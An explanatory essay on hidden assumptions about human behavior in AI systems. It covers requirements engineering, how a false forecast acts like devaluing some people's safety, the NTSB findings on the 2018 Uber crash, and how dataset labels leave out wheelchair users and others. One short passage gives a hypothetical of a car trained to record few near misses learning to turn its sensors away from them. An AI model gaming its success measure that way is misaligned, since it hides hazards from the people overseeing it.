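# Hidden assumptions about normal human behavior in AI systems

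## How can an assumption about people act as an objective?

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software did not assign the goal of crossing to people it detected away from a crosswalk.

Anyone who designs a machine that works among people has to guess what those people will do. A carmaker guesses where pedestrians cross and how closely a driver watches the road, and the maker of a chatbot guesses what users will type. Such a guess is a *behavioral assumption*, a belief about how people will act that a system's design depends on. Designers cannot avoid making these assumptions, most of which are harmless. An assumption causes problems when it is wrong for some people and nobody in a position to notice knows that the design depends on it. A *hidden assumption* is one that nobody wrote down, or that the people who need to know about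 it have never heard of. *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems* (Harel, Aßmann and colleagues, 2023) uses the term in much the same sense.

In a system that chooses its actions by weighing outcomes, a wrong factual assumption about people can have the same effect as a decision that harm to some people counts for less, or for nothing.

### Requirements, specifications and facts about the world

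Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system is for, has had a vocabulary for this problem since the 1990s. A *requirement* describes what should be true in the world once the system is running. A *specification* describes what the system must do, in terms of its inputs and outputs. *Environment assumptions*, which link the two, describe what is supposed to hold in the world whatever the system does.

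In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, the computer scientists Jackson and Zave (1995) analyze a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants entries never to exceed payments and everyone who has paid to be able to get in. The software cannot detect an entry. It receives one signal when a visitor inserts a coin and another when a visitor pushes the barrier halfway round, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. To derive a program from these requirements, Jackson and Zave need two facts about the turnstile. Each push leads to one entry before the next push can happen, and hydraulic damping keeps successive pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart. Given those facts, the software only has to keep pushes from outnumbering coins, which it does by locking the barrier within 760 milliseconds of the push that uses up the last coin.

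Some of the relevant facts are about how visitors behave. Jackson and Zave point out that the zoo does not want payments and entries to alternate strictly, because that would inconvenience a teacher with a group of children. A program that ignored every extra coin until somebody had walked through could run without a fault and still leave most of the class outside. The assumption that visitors pay and enter one at a time also fails if two children squeeze through on one push, because entries can then exceed payments even though the software meets its specification.

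Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relation between the three as

E, S ⊢ R

where E stands for the environment assumptions, S for the specification, R for the requirement, and the symbol ⊢ means that R follows from the other two. Nothing in the formula lets S deliver R alone. If E is false, the reasoning from E and S to R may still be flawless, but it no longer gives any assurance about the world. Jackson's conclusion is that the hardware can perform correctly and the software can satisfy its specification while the results are disastrous.

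Beliefs about people are an especially weak part of a design, because a machine has little power to make them true. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde calls such beliefs "expectations", because they prescribe behavior that the machine cannot enforce. His running example is an automatic handbrake that releases when the engine speeds up. The design assumes that the engine speeds up when the driver presses the accelerator, and that the driver presses the accelerator when she wants to leave. But the air conditioner also speeds up the engine, so on a hot day the brake can release when the driver does not want to leave. In *What are requirements?*, Easterbrook (2004) describes a door that opens to a valid password. It keeps strangers out of an office where the staff remember their passwords and guard them, but the same program fails in a care home where residents share passwords because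 they cannot remember their own.

The method that exposes these assumptions about people can also help hide them from programmers. According to *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012), Zave and Jackson consider the requirements work complete once engineers have found a suitable pair of assumptions and specification. The remaining work is largely the technical task of implementing the specification. Jackson thinks a good specification should let programmers work without thinking about the environment. This division of labor is sensible, but it leaves the assumptions about people out of the document programmers work from, so most of them will never see an assumption that is wrong.

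Machine learning makes the assumption harder to find, because often nobody wrote it down. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) applies Zave and Jackson's formula to systems that learn from data, where the assumptions lie in the choice of training examples and the conditions developers had in mind. The researchers built a simulated braking system from a learned pedestrian detector and a simple brake controller, then varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing. The car failed to brake properly in cases that included small children, people crossing from left to right, and bad weather. Because the system was simulated and deliberately minimal, these results don't give a failure rate for real cars, but they show that a requirement can hold under one set of assumptions and fail under another that the designers would also have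 accepted as normal. Few people, for example, would think to write down the assumption that pedestrians come from the right.

### From a probability to a weight

An *automated driving system*, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged, typically works in stages. Detection finds an object, and classification gives it a type, such as pedestrian or bicycle. Prediction forecasts its path, often from a *predicted goal*, the destination or maneuver the software attributes to another road user. Planning then chooses the car's path, and control turns the plan into steering and braking. Bennaceur and colleagues, who group the first two stages as perception, note that open-source platforms such as Apollo and Autoware consist of loosely coupled modules that exchange messages. A planner in such a system can receive a forecast without any record of the assumption that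 produced it.

Suppose the planner is comparing actions, such as slowing down or driving on, while a person at the roadside may behave in various ways, such as crossing or staying put. Write C(a, h) for the cost of action a if the person's behavior turns out to be h. The planner picks the action a with the lowest value of

Σ q(h) · C(a, h)

where the sum runs over all the behaviors h, and q(h) is the probability that the software assigns to each. Decision theorists call q a belief, and for a program the word means no more than the number that enters this calculation. Real planners are messier, but any planner that trades risk against delay does something of this general shape.

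Now let p(h) be the true probability of each behavior. Multiplying and dividing by p(h) changes nothing, so long as p(h) is not zero:

Σ q(h) · C(a, h) = Σ p(h) · [q(h) / p(h)] · C(a, h)

A system with false beliefs and the right costs chooses the same action as a system with accurate beliefs whose costs under each behavior h are multiplied by q(h)/p(h), where p(h) is the true probability of h and q(h) is the first system's estimate. If a car's software rates a behavior ten times less likely than it is, the car drives as it would if the estimate were correct but harm to people who behave that way counted a tenth as much.

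Suppose a car's designers assign a penalty of 1 to slowing down, which always prevents a collision, and a penalty of 10,000 to a collision. The true chance that a person standing at this spot will cross in front of the car is 1 in 2,000. Driving on then has an expected penalty of 10,000 ÷ 2,000 = 5, which is more than 1, so the car should slow. Over 2,000 such encounters, the total penalty is 2,000 if the car always slows and 10,000 on average if it never does.

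If q is zero for crossing at this spot, the planner computes an expected harm of 0 for driving on and 1 for slowing, so it drives on. The software still assigns a collision its full penalty of 10,000, and anyone who inspected the penalty table would find nothing wrong with it. A safety team that responds to a near miss by raising the penalty for hitting pedestrians will not change how the car treats this pedestrian, because any penalty multiplied by zero is still zero.

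The car's choice changes well before q reaches zero. It drives on whenever q is below 1 in 10,000, so underestimating the true probability by a factor of a little over five is enough. At q = 1 in 20,000, the planner acts like one that uses the true probability but a collision penalty of 1,000 instead of 10,000.

How much weight the car gives a pedestrian's safety depends on her conduct. A woman who crosses at the marked crosswalk has the full protection of the cost table, but she may have none if she crosses fifty meters down the road. The car can drive as if some lives matter more than others even if no designer believes that. Reviewers would object to this value judgment if it were an explicit line in the cost table, but they may mistake it for a technical detail when it is written as a forecast.

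### Where the equivalence stops

The two systems make the same choice in a given situation, but they diverge when new evidence arrives. Observation can correct a belief but not an objective, because seeing a person more clearly gives a system no reason to raise the low value it puts on that person's safety.

In the version of the example where q is 1 in 20,000, suppose the person steps off the curb, and that this movement is 100 times more likely in someone about to cross than in someone who is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, raises q to about 1 in 200. The expected harm of driving on rises from 0.5 to about 50, so the mistaken belief is corrected in time for the car to slow.

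If q is zero, no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by a factor that reflects how well the evidence fits, and zero times any factor is zero. The forecast stays the same even if the person walks into the lane in front of the car. Beliefs differ from objectives because evidence can change them, so a probability fixed at zero acts like an objective. A rule that never offers "crossing" as a possible goal for a certain class of people has the same effect as setting q to zero. Some forecasting models partly guard against this. *Noisy rationality*, for example, assumes that people choose better options more often but not always, so it gives some probability to every option in its list, though none to an option missing from the list. The zero affects only the parts of the car that use the forecast, so it would not affect a separate emergency brake that responds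 to any object in the car's path.

The equivalence also holds only locally, because the multiplier is q(h)/p(h) and p differs from street to street. If q stays at 1 in 20,000 but the car is on a road outside a bar at closing time, where the true chance that a person steps out might be 1 in 50, the planner acts as though a collision cost 25, compared with 1,000 on the first street. One false belief therefore corresponds to many objectives, and the implied cost of a collision is lowest where people most often do what the software assumes they almost never do. If a behavior never occurs, p is zero and the conversion fails. A car that brakes for an impossible event is too cautious, and no reweighting of costs under true beliefs would reproduce that.

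Decision theorists have found the same ambiguity in human choices, which they call *state-dependent utility*. Expected utility theory explains a choice by multiplying the probability of each state of the world by the value that the chooser places on what she would get in it. If that value depends on the state itself, an observer who sees only her choices cannot tell a small probability from a small value, because the choices reflect only their product. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines an expert on a foreign election who believes that a certain candidate will win, but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no payoff could matter to her if it happened. Money that arrives only if he wins is worthless to her, so an observer who relied on her bets would wrongly conclude that she is sure he will lose. Similarly, when the car drives on past a man at the curb, an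 observer cannot tell whether its software treated his crossing as impossible or gave no weight to harming him.

Baccelli argues that no complete solution can rest on choices alone. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, had proposed getting further by also using the person's preferences under a hypothetical set of probabilities and requiring her actual preferences to be consistent with them. A person has to imagine those probabilities, but engineers can enter them directly into software. They can feed the planner a forecast in which the man crosses with a probability of one half and watch whether the car brakes. If it brakes, the penalty for hitting him is adequate and the forecast is at fault. This distinction doesn't matter for predicting what the car will do on the same road tomorrow, but an engineer who has to fix the car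 needs to know which of the two to change.

### Failures that look similar

A software bug is a program's failure to meet its specification. Jackson cites the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine as a case of relatively straightforward programming errors, and distinguishes it from cases where the program is correct but the reasoning about its environment is wrong. Tests can find bugs by comparing a program with its specification, but a program that meets its specification will pass even if the specification rests on a false belief about people. If the testers share that belief, they will not think to write the scenario that would expose it.

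Reward hacking, the exploitation of a flawed measure of success, is a closer comparison, because the program also does what its designers literally specified. For example, a car rewarded in training for recording few near misses might learn to turn its sensors away from them. The measure is at fault, and better information would only help the car avoid recording near misses. In the turnstile, handbrake and invented crossing examples, the system isn't searching for a loophole. The penalty for a collision may be correct, and giving the system true probabilities would fix the problem.

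An assumption can also become false after deployment. Jackson warns that a new system changes its surroundings in ways that are hard to predict, and that traffic patterns and human habits are notorious for this. The assumptions therefore have to describe the world as it will be once the machine is in it. If pedestrians learn that driverless cars always stop and begin to step out more freely, an assumption that was true at launch becomes false, and a company can detect the change by comparing this year's data with last year's. It can't detect an assumption that was false from the start this way, because the data look the same throughout. For example, people crossed in the middle of the block long before anyone tested a driverless car, so an assumption that they cross only at corners would have been false from the first day.

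## What did investigators find in the 2018 Uber crash?

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing in the middle of a block, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 with an automated driving system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

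The fullest account of the crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents to find their probable causes, but does not assign legal blame. Its *Vehicle Automation Report*, a shorter technical document released two weeks before the agency adopted the final report, covers only the car's automation.

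The road was dry and lit. The median Herzberg stepped from had four signs prohibiting pedestrians from crossing, but also an X of red brick that looked like a footpath. Investigators could not work out how she had reached the median. After the crash, the city replaced the brick with rocks that are hard to walk on.

### The last six seconds

The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It predicted the object's path using the typical goal for that label and the object's *tracking history*, its stored past positions. The NTSB used data from Uber to reconstruct how the system handled Herzberg.

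| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Radar detected her for the first time |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | Lidar, a laser sensor, detected her as a new object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | No response |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between left lane and stationary | No response |
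| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No response |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane, beside the car | No response |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognized an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
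| 0.02 | 39.0 | None recorded | None recorded | Operator took the steering wheel |
| 0 | 39 | None recorded | None recorded | Impact |

The car slowed slightly before the alarm because its route turned right at the next intersection, not in response to Herzberg. The operator first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber deliberately programmed the software to hold back its braking for one second after detecting an emergency, a delay it called "action suppression". A false alarm could make the car brake violently for nothing, so the pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. Uber's engineers counted a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision would take braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, or a change in braking faster than 5 meters per second cubed.

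The operator got no alert when the one-second pause began. After the pause, the software would brake up to the limit if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, but would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. According to Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of the agency's preliminary report, Uber told investigators that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control. The final account was narrower, in that the software could brake hard, but only after the pause and only if the collision was still avoidable.

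Removing the pause would not have saved Herzberg by itself. Uber limited how quickly braking could increase, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 meters per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds remained. By a rough calculation, braking at once within Uber's limits would have slowed the car from 43 mph to about 35. To stop the car in time, the software would have had to forecast Herzberg's path correctly several seconds earlier.

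### Why the forecast failed

The NTSB attributes the failed forecast to a combination of three features of the software. The software never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it treated her as a new object and dropped her tracking history. It also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk.

When the software labeled something in a traffic lane as a vehicle or a bicycle, it generally gave that object the goal of moving along the lane with the traffic. It gave an "other" object no goal, treated it as stationary, and counted it as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. Herzberg was walking across the lanes. For about four seconds, the software predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel up the left lane beside the car, neither of which would have put her in front of it.

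Her past positions would have shown that she was moving sideways, but each time the software gave her a new label, it discarded them and started again from what was typical for that label. Discarding this evidence had much the same effect as fixing a probability at zero.

Unbroken tracking might not have been enough either. The system classified Herzberg as a bicycle for about a second, from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and for nearly all of that time it predicted that she would stay in the left lane. The NTSB cautions that path prediction depended on many factors, but this suggests that a second of sideways movement did not outweigh the goal of following the lane.

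The software did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk, but this had a less direct effect. The rule could apply only to an object labeled "pedestrian", and the software never gave Herzberg that label. If it had done so for a moment between two other labels, the rule would have mattered, because the software would have had neither a tracking history nor a goal from which to predict that she would cross. That night, the software mispredicted her path because of an assumption that anything in a lane travels along it. This is true of nearly all cars and most bicycles, but not of a person wheeling a bicycle across the road.

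### Could the car see jaywalkers?

News coverage mostly gave a simpler explanation. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had not programmed the car to recognize and react to jaywalkers. Knowles (2019), writing in the Washington Post, reported that Uber had not designed it to recognize a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. Fink (2019) quoted two other journalists who said much the same in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Couldn’t Detect People Outside of Crosswalks*. The reporters had some basis for this. According to an NTSB document quoted by NBC Boston, the car could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless the object was near a crosswalk.

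In the final report, however, the NTSB found that the system could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. It could still predict a midblock crossing from a person's observed velocity, as long as it kept detecting the person and classifying them as a pedestrian. The final report is more credible on this point because the software had a specific rule for pedestrians away from crosswalks, which would have been useless if the system could not classify anyone there as a pedestrian.

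The NTSB's wording added to the confusion. In its automation report, the agency wrote that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, or correctly predicted her goal, "because she was crossing" at a location without a crosswalk. Taken literally, this means that the system mislabeled her because of where she was crossing. The agency repeated most of that sentence in the factual part of its final report, but separated the two problems in its analysis. There, it attributed the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the difficulty of identifying objects, which it called a challenge for any automated driving system, and the failure to predict her goal to a limit of Uber's design.

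The documents also differ about the first label. The text of the automation report gives it as "other", but that report's table and the final report both give "vehicle". The mistake may have arisen because "other" was the lidar's first label, which came 0.4 seconds after the radar's.

These distinctions affect what an engineer would fix. A car that cannot see people away from crosswalks needs better perception. Uber's car also needed to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing midblock.

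### What Uber already knew

Uber's staff had ample evidence that people cross city streets between crosswalks. The NTSB reported that the company's test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times by the time of the crash. Operators, including the one in the crash, told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians while the cars were driving themselves, though another part of the NTSB's report says "occasionally".

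The NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report* lists jaywalkers among the traffic scenarios that operator trainees studied, along with non-compliant drivers, bicyclists and animals. On a closed course, trainees faced motorized pedestrian dummies and practiced scanning for people both on and off crosswalks.

One part of the company was therefore training operators to expect jaywalkers, while its software had no jaywalking goal to assign to pedestrians. Uber's self-driving group had a technical team for system safety, but it had no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to assessing the risk of testing on public roads. The head of operations had that duty on top of other work and had no experience in safety management. The NTSB does not explain who chose the rule about pedestrians, or whether anyone compared it with what the operators were seeing.

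Uber's crash record would not have exposed the gap. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and no test car hit a pedestrian. But if an operator brakes in time for a jaywalker, there is no collision to record, so a clean record with pedestrians could not show that the software could handle them alone.

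In a statement attached to the final report, the agency's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that more than 70 percent of US pedestrian deaths happen between intersections, away from crosswalks, and nearly 75 percent happen in the dark. Herzberg was also crossing between intersections in the dark.

### The operator as a safeguard

Uber's design also assumed that an attentive operator would see a hazard and step in. The company required operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. The software's emergency rules relied on the operator as the main safeguard whenever preventing a collision would take more braking than the rules permitted.

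According to the NTSB, video from a camera facing the driver's seat showed that the operator spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. The last glance began about 6 seconds before impact, shortly before the radar detected Herzberg, and lasted about 5 seconds. Records from the streaming service show her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data show no interaction in the last 19 minutes.

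An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash. The car came out of a long curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when Herzberg had just entered the next lane. It needed about 2.1 seconds to stop under full braking. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and begin to respond. Police later placed an officer with a bicycle on the road at the same time of night, and the officer driving could see their colleague from 637 feet away.

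The design did little to bring a distracted operator's attention back to the road, since the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB also cites decades of research on *automation complacency*, the tendency of people to monitor a machine less closely when it rarely fails. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself.

As with jaywalkers, Uber had its own evidence against the assumption. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed video from inside its cars and found that 18 operators had broken its phone rules, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed the rest. But supervisors rarely checked the footage unless someone had reported a colleague, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

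The company had also removed a second person from the car. Until the fall of 2017, another employee sat in the passenger seat, followed the car's path on a laptop and noted unusual events. Uber combined the two jobs after it installed a tablet that made note-taking easier, a change that also let it put more cars on the road. In the NTSB's view, a second person could also spot hazards, and their presence reminded the driver of her duties. The sole operator now had to look away from the road, at least occasionally, to use the tablet.

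The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Both reasons are technically sensible, but the NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

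Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, with different speeds and angles. With factory braking and no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed, so its results are probably somewhat optimistic. But a physical test supports them. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, drove the same model toward a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

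### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then, the NTSB reports, the software could assign the goal of crossing midblock to a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk. It also kept an object's past positions when the object's label changed. Uber had eliminated action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of an unavoidable collision, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 meters per second cubed. Uber had also changed the frequency of its own radars, which allowed the Volvo system to stay on.

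Uber also went back to two operators in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The company also set up a separate safety department.

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. The new version labeled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, when she was about 88 meters away, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It began braking more than 4 seconds before impact, early enough to prevent the crash.

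This was Uber's own simulation of a crash it had already studied closely, so it is weak evidence about how the software would treat other people in other places. It also can't show how much the new goal of crossing midblock contributed. According to the NTSB's automation report, the new version included other changes besides the ones that investigators described. Even the old rules might have predicted Herzberg's crossing from her velocity once the software had labeled her correctly and kept that label.

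### Which cause matters most?

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

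There is good evidence for putting the operator first among the causes. She broke a rule she knew, put the phone in place before the drive began, and would probably have had time to stop if she had been watching the road. Tempe police called the crash "entirely avoidable" in a report quoted by AZ Bike Law. The human-factors site Visual Expert objects that the NTSB accepted that people monitor automation badly, then blamed the person doing the monitoring. This is a strong objection to Uber's decision to rely on one unsupervised person for hours at a time, but a weaker defense of this operator, since streaming a television show goes beyond the ordinary lapses of attention that the research describes.

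The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on the company. "Safety starts at the top," he said, according to the workplace-safety magazine ISHN. This reading explains why so many safeguards were missing at once, including the second operator, the video checks and the factory brakes. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* also criticizes the state, whose oversight committee for self-driving vehicles met only twice. A weak safety culture explains why nobody caught the problem with the software's forecasts or made up for it, but not why the software made those forecasts.

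Herzberg's impairment has the least bearing on the software. Her blood contained methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicates impairment, and the NTSB considers this a possible reason she crossed in front of an approaching car and did not get out of its way. A sober person might have waited or stepped back, but the software would have applied the same rules to a sober person pushing a bicycle along the same line. Intoxicated pedestrians are not rare, either. Landsberg said that about 40 percent of fatally injured pedestrians are under the influence of alcohol.

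It is harder to tell whether this was a hidden assumption or a known limitation that Uber managed badly. The NTSB favors the second. It concludes that Uber did not adequately manage the "anticipated safety risk" of its system's limits, including its inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. Trainers and operators knew that people cross midblock. It is less clear whether they knew that the software had no goal for midblock crossing. Trainees learned about the system's limitations, but the NTSB doesn't specify which ones, and in November 2019 an Uber spokeswoman declined to tell reporters how long the company had known of the problem.

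The people who wrote the software may still have been unaware of the assumption, even though trainers and operators could have corrected it. The available evidence clearly shows that Uber managed a foreseeable risk badly, and a hidden assumption could plausibly explain how the risk arose. Nothing in the NTSB's findings suggests that anyone at Uber decided that jaywalkers mattered less.

An attentive operator, the factory brakes or the later software would each probably have prevented the death or made the impact much slower. Of the people in the car program whom these accounts discuss, prosecutors charged only the operator, in September 2020. Visual Expert reports that she agreed to plead guilty to endangerment. Her attention might have saved Herzberg, but it would not have changed the software's forecast for the next person who wheeled a bicycle across the road.

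## How does a list of object types decide what people are expected to do?

Uber's software had four labels for anything its sensors detected, and it used the label to predict where the object would go. Any automated driving system that sorts objects into types before predicting their paths has a *perception ontology*, which is the set of types it can assign and the relations between them, such as the one between a rider and a bicycle. Each type carries expectations about how its members move, even though the list looks like a neutral inventory of the road.

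### From a type to a path

A classifier scores each detected object against every type on the list and assigns it one. That type determines a motion model, which is a rule for how objects of that type move, and a set of possible goals. The system uses both to forecast the object's path, so if no goal in the set would lead a person along a certain path, the planner doesn't account for that path.

Camara, Bellotto and colleagues (2020), in *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II*, surveyed how researchers made these forecasts for pedestrians. Many of the methods are now history, but they make the assumptions easy to see. One basic model describes a walker with three equations:

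ẋ = u₁ cos θ

ẏ = u₁ sin θ

θ̇ = u₂

Here x and y give her position, θ is the direction she faces, u₁ is her forward speed, u₂ is how quickly she turns, and a dot means a rate of change. A person in this model can move only along the line she faces, so she can't sidestep. Some wheelchair users travel backward by pushing against the ground with their feet. The equations allow this when u₁ is negative, but a program that sets θ from the direction someone's body faces and is built to predict forward movement will forecast a path in the wrong direction.

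Models like this predict walking paths reliably when the software has the pedestrian's destination, according to Camara and colleagues, but it rarely does, so it needs candidate goals. Some of the methods they survey place likely goals on a map automatically, and others learn them from the paths of earlier pedestrians. Vasishta and colleagues built a model aimed especially at hazardous behavior such as crossing in unauthorized places, so anyone who looked could have found the idea of a jaywalking goal.

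A forecast that took every possibility into account would be

P(path) = Σ P(type) · P(goal | type) · P(path | goal, type)

where the sum runs over every combination of type and goal, and the vertical bar means "given". If a type's list lacks a goal, P(goal | type) is zero for that goal. A system that keeps only the likeliest type also throws away the rest of the sum.

Suppose a classifier gives a woman wheeling a bicycle a 60 percent chance of being a cyclist and a 40 percent chance of being a pedestrian. The software assigns cyclists at this spot a 1 percent chance of crossing the lane and pedestrians a 30 percent chance. If it uses both types, it calculates her chance of crossing as 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.30, or about 13 percent. If it uses only the more likely type, its estimate from the same sensor evidence is 1 percent.

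Engineers train classifiers and forecasters on examples that people have labeled, so a dataset's object types can carry over from one model to another. The driverless-taxi company Waymo publishes the Waymo Open Dataset for researchers. Its perception part has boxes around vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. Its motion part, which researchers use to train forecasters, has the same types except signs. The code for the motion data also has values for "other" and "unset", according to the documentation of py123d's *Waymo Open Dataset* converter. A model trained on the perception data generated the boxes in the motion data, so an annotator's decision about who is a pedestrian can affect forecasters trained on that model's output. Waymo notes that the public dataset does not reflect everything its own cars can do.

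### Who counts as a pedestrian?

Software that forecasts by type starts by treating all members of a type alike. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) reproduces Waymo's labeling rules, under which annotators label people on skateboards, Segways and kick scooters, including electric ones, as pedestrians. But an electric scooter moves more like a bicycle than like a person on foot. *nuScenes* (2020), which introduced a widely used dataset of driving in Boston and Singapore, reports that moving pedestrians in the dataset average 1.3 meters per second and moving bicycles average 4. The software can correct for this difference once it detects that the rider is moving, but while she waits at the curb, the pedestrian label gives it no reason to expect her to enter the road at a bicycle's speed.

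Other datasets classify road users differently. *Mixed Signals* (2025) has a separate type for small personal vehicles such as electric scooters and hoverboards. *InfraParis* (2023) classes wheelchair users as "riders", along with people on motorbikes, horses and road-cleaning vehicles. Camara and colleagues leave wheelchair users out of their survey because they define pedestrians as people who walk under their own power.

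Object types also usually exclude one another, which causes trouble when a person fits two of them. Under the Waymo rules, someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, and the label leaves out the bicycle. The rules for cyclists, which *CorrMem* (2026) quotes, also exclude anyone walking with a bicycle. *MicroVision* (2026), a dataset filmed from bicycles and scooters, treats the person and the bicycle as separate objects, a pedestrian and a vehicle. Its only type for a bicycle without a rider is "stationary bicycle", even when someone is wheeling it across a road. The labeling company Scale AI offers a combined type, "Pedestrian with Object". In the older *SemanticKITTI* (2019), anyone standing within arm's reach of a bicycle is a bicyclist.

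Each rule is defensible for some purpose. *SemanticKITTI* uses laser scans and reports that a single scan had too few points to separate a rider from the vehicle. But a forecaster trained on its labels would learn about people like Elaine Herzberg mostly from examples of people riding, while one trained on Waymo's would learn from examples of people walking.

People can also change type. The Waymo rules label a person as a cyclist once she is in the riding position, and as a pedestrian again when she gets off and walks. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) explains that in nuScenes, an object keeps one class for as long as annotators track it. This works for a truck, but a person who gets off her bicycle and starts walking can change class only if annotators end one track and begin another, so the data won't show her as the same person throughout.

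Written rules are also an imperfect guide to what a model learns. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* found that Waymo's labels often broke Waymo's rules. To test its system fairly, the paper had to use hand-picked images whose labels followed the rules, 101 in total.

### What happens to people without a type?

Someone has to decide how a system treats an object that fits no type. Uber chose to treat "other" objects as stationary. *Source code for mmdet3d.datasets.nuscenes_mono_dataset*, part of the research toolkit MMDetection3D, lists default states for objects whose type is known: pedestrians are moving, cars are parked and bicycles have no rider. Such defaults do little harm in research code, but a self-driving car that assumes another car is parked is in effect predicting that it will stay still.

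Annotation can also leave people out of the data before any software uses it. Under Waymo's rules, annotators leave an object unlabeled if they can't tell from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian. This keeps guesses out of the dataset, but it also excludes some people whose clothing, posture or load makes them hard to recognize. Waymo's *Perception* documentation also describes "No Label Zones", such as the opposite side of a highway, where annotators label nothing.

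The nuScenes dataset labels some people whom its detection benchmark, the public contest that ranks detectors, leaves out. Its annotators used 23 classes, including wheelchair, stroller and personal mobility device. For the benchmark, the dataset's makers reduced these to 10. They merged adults, children, construction workers and police officers into "pedestrian". They mapped nine other classes, including wheelchair, stroller and personal mobility device, to "void", which means that the benchmark doesn't use them. The full names of these three classes begin with "human.pedestrian", so the dataset's own scheme classifies them as pedestrians.

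*nuScenes* describes merging similar classes and removing those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. The third-party *data card nuScenes* lists 503 boxes for wheelchairs, 1,072 for strollers and 395 for personal mobility devices, all far below that limit. Police officers had only 727 but stayed in the benchmark because they were merged with pedestrians. A class of objects that people push or pull was excluded despite having 24,605 boxes, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. Somebody decided that police officers, but not wheelchair users, were similar enough to pedestrians to be merged with them. That decision was probably based on shape and movement, and was reasonable on those grounds, but it left wheelchair users without a type.

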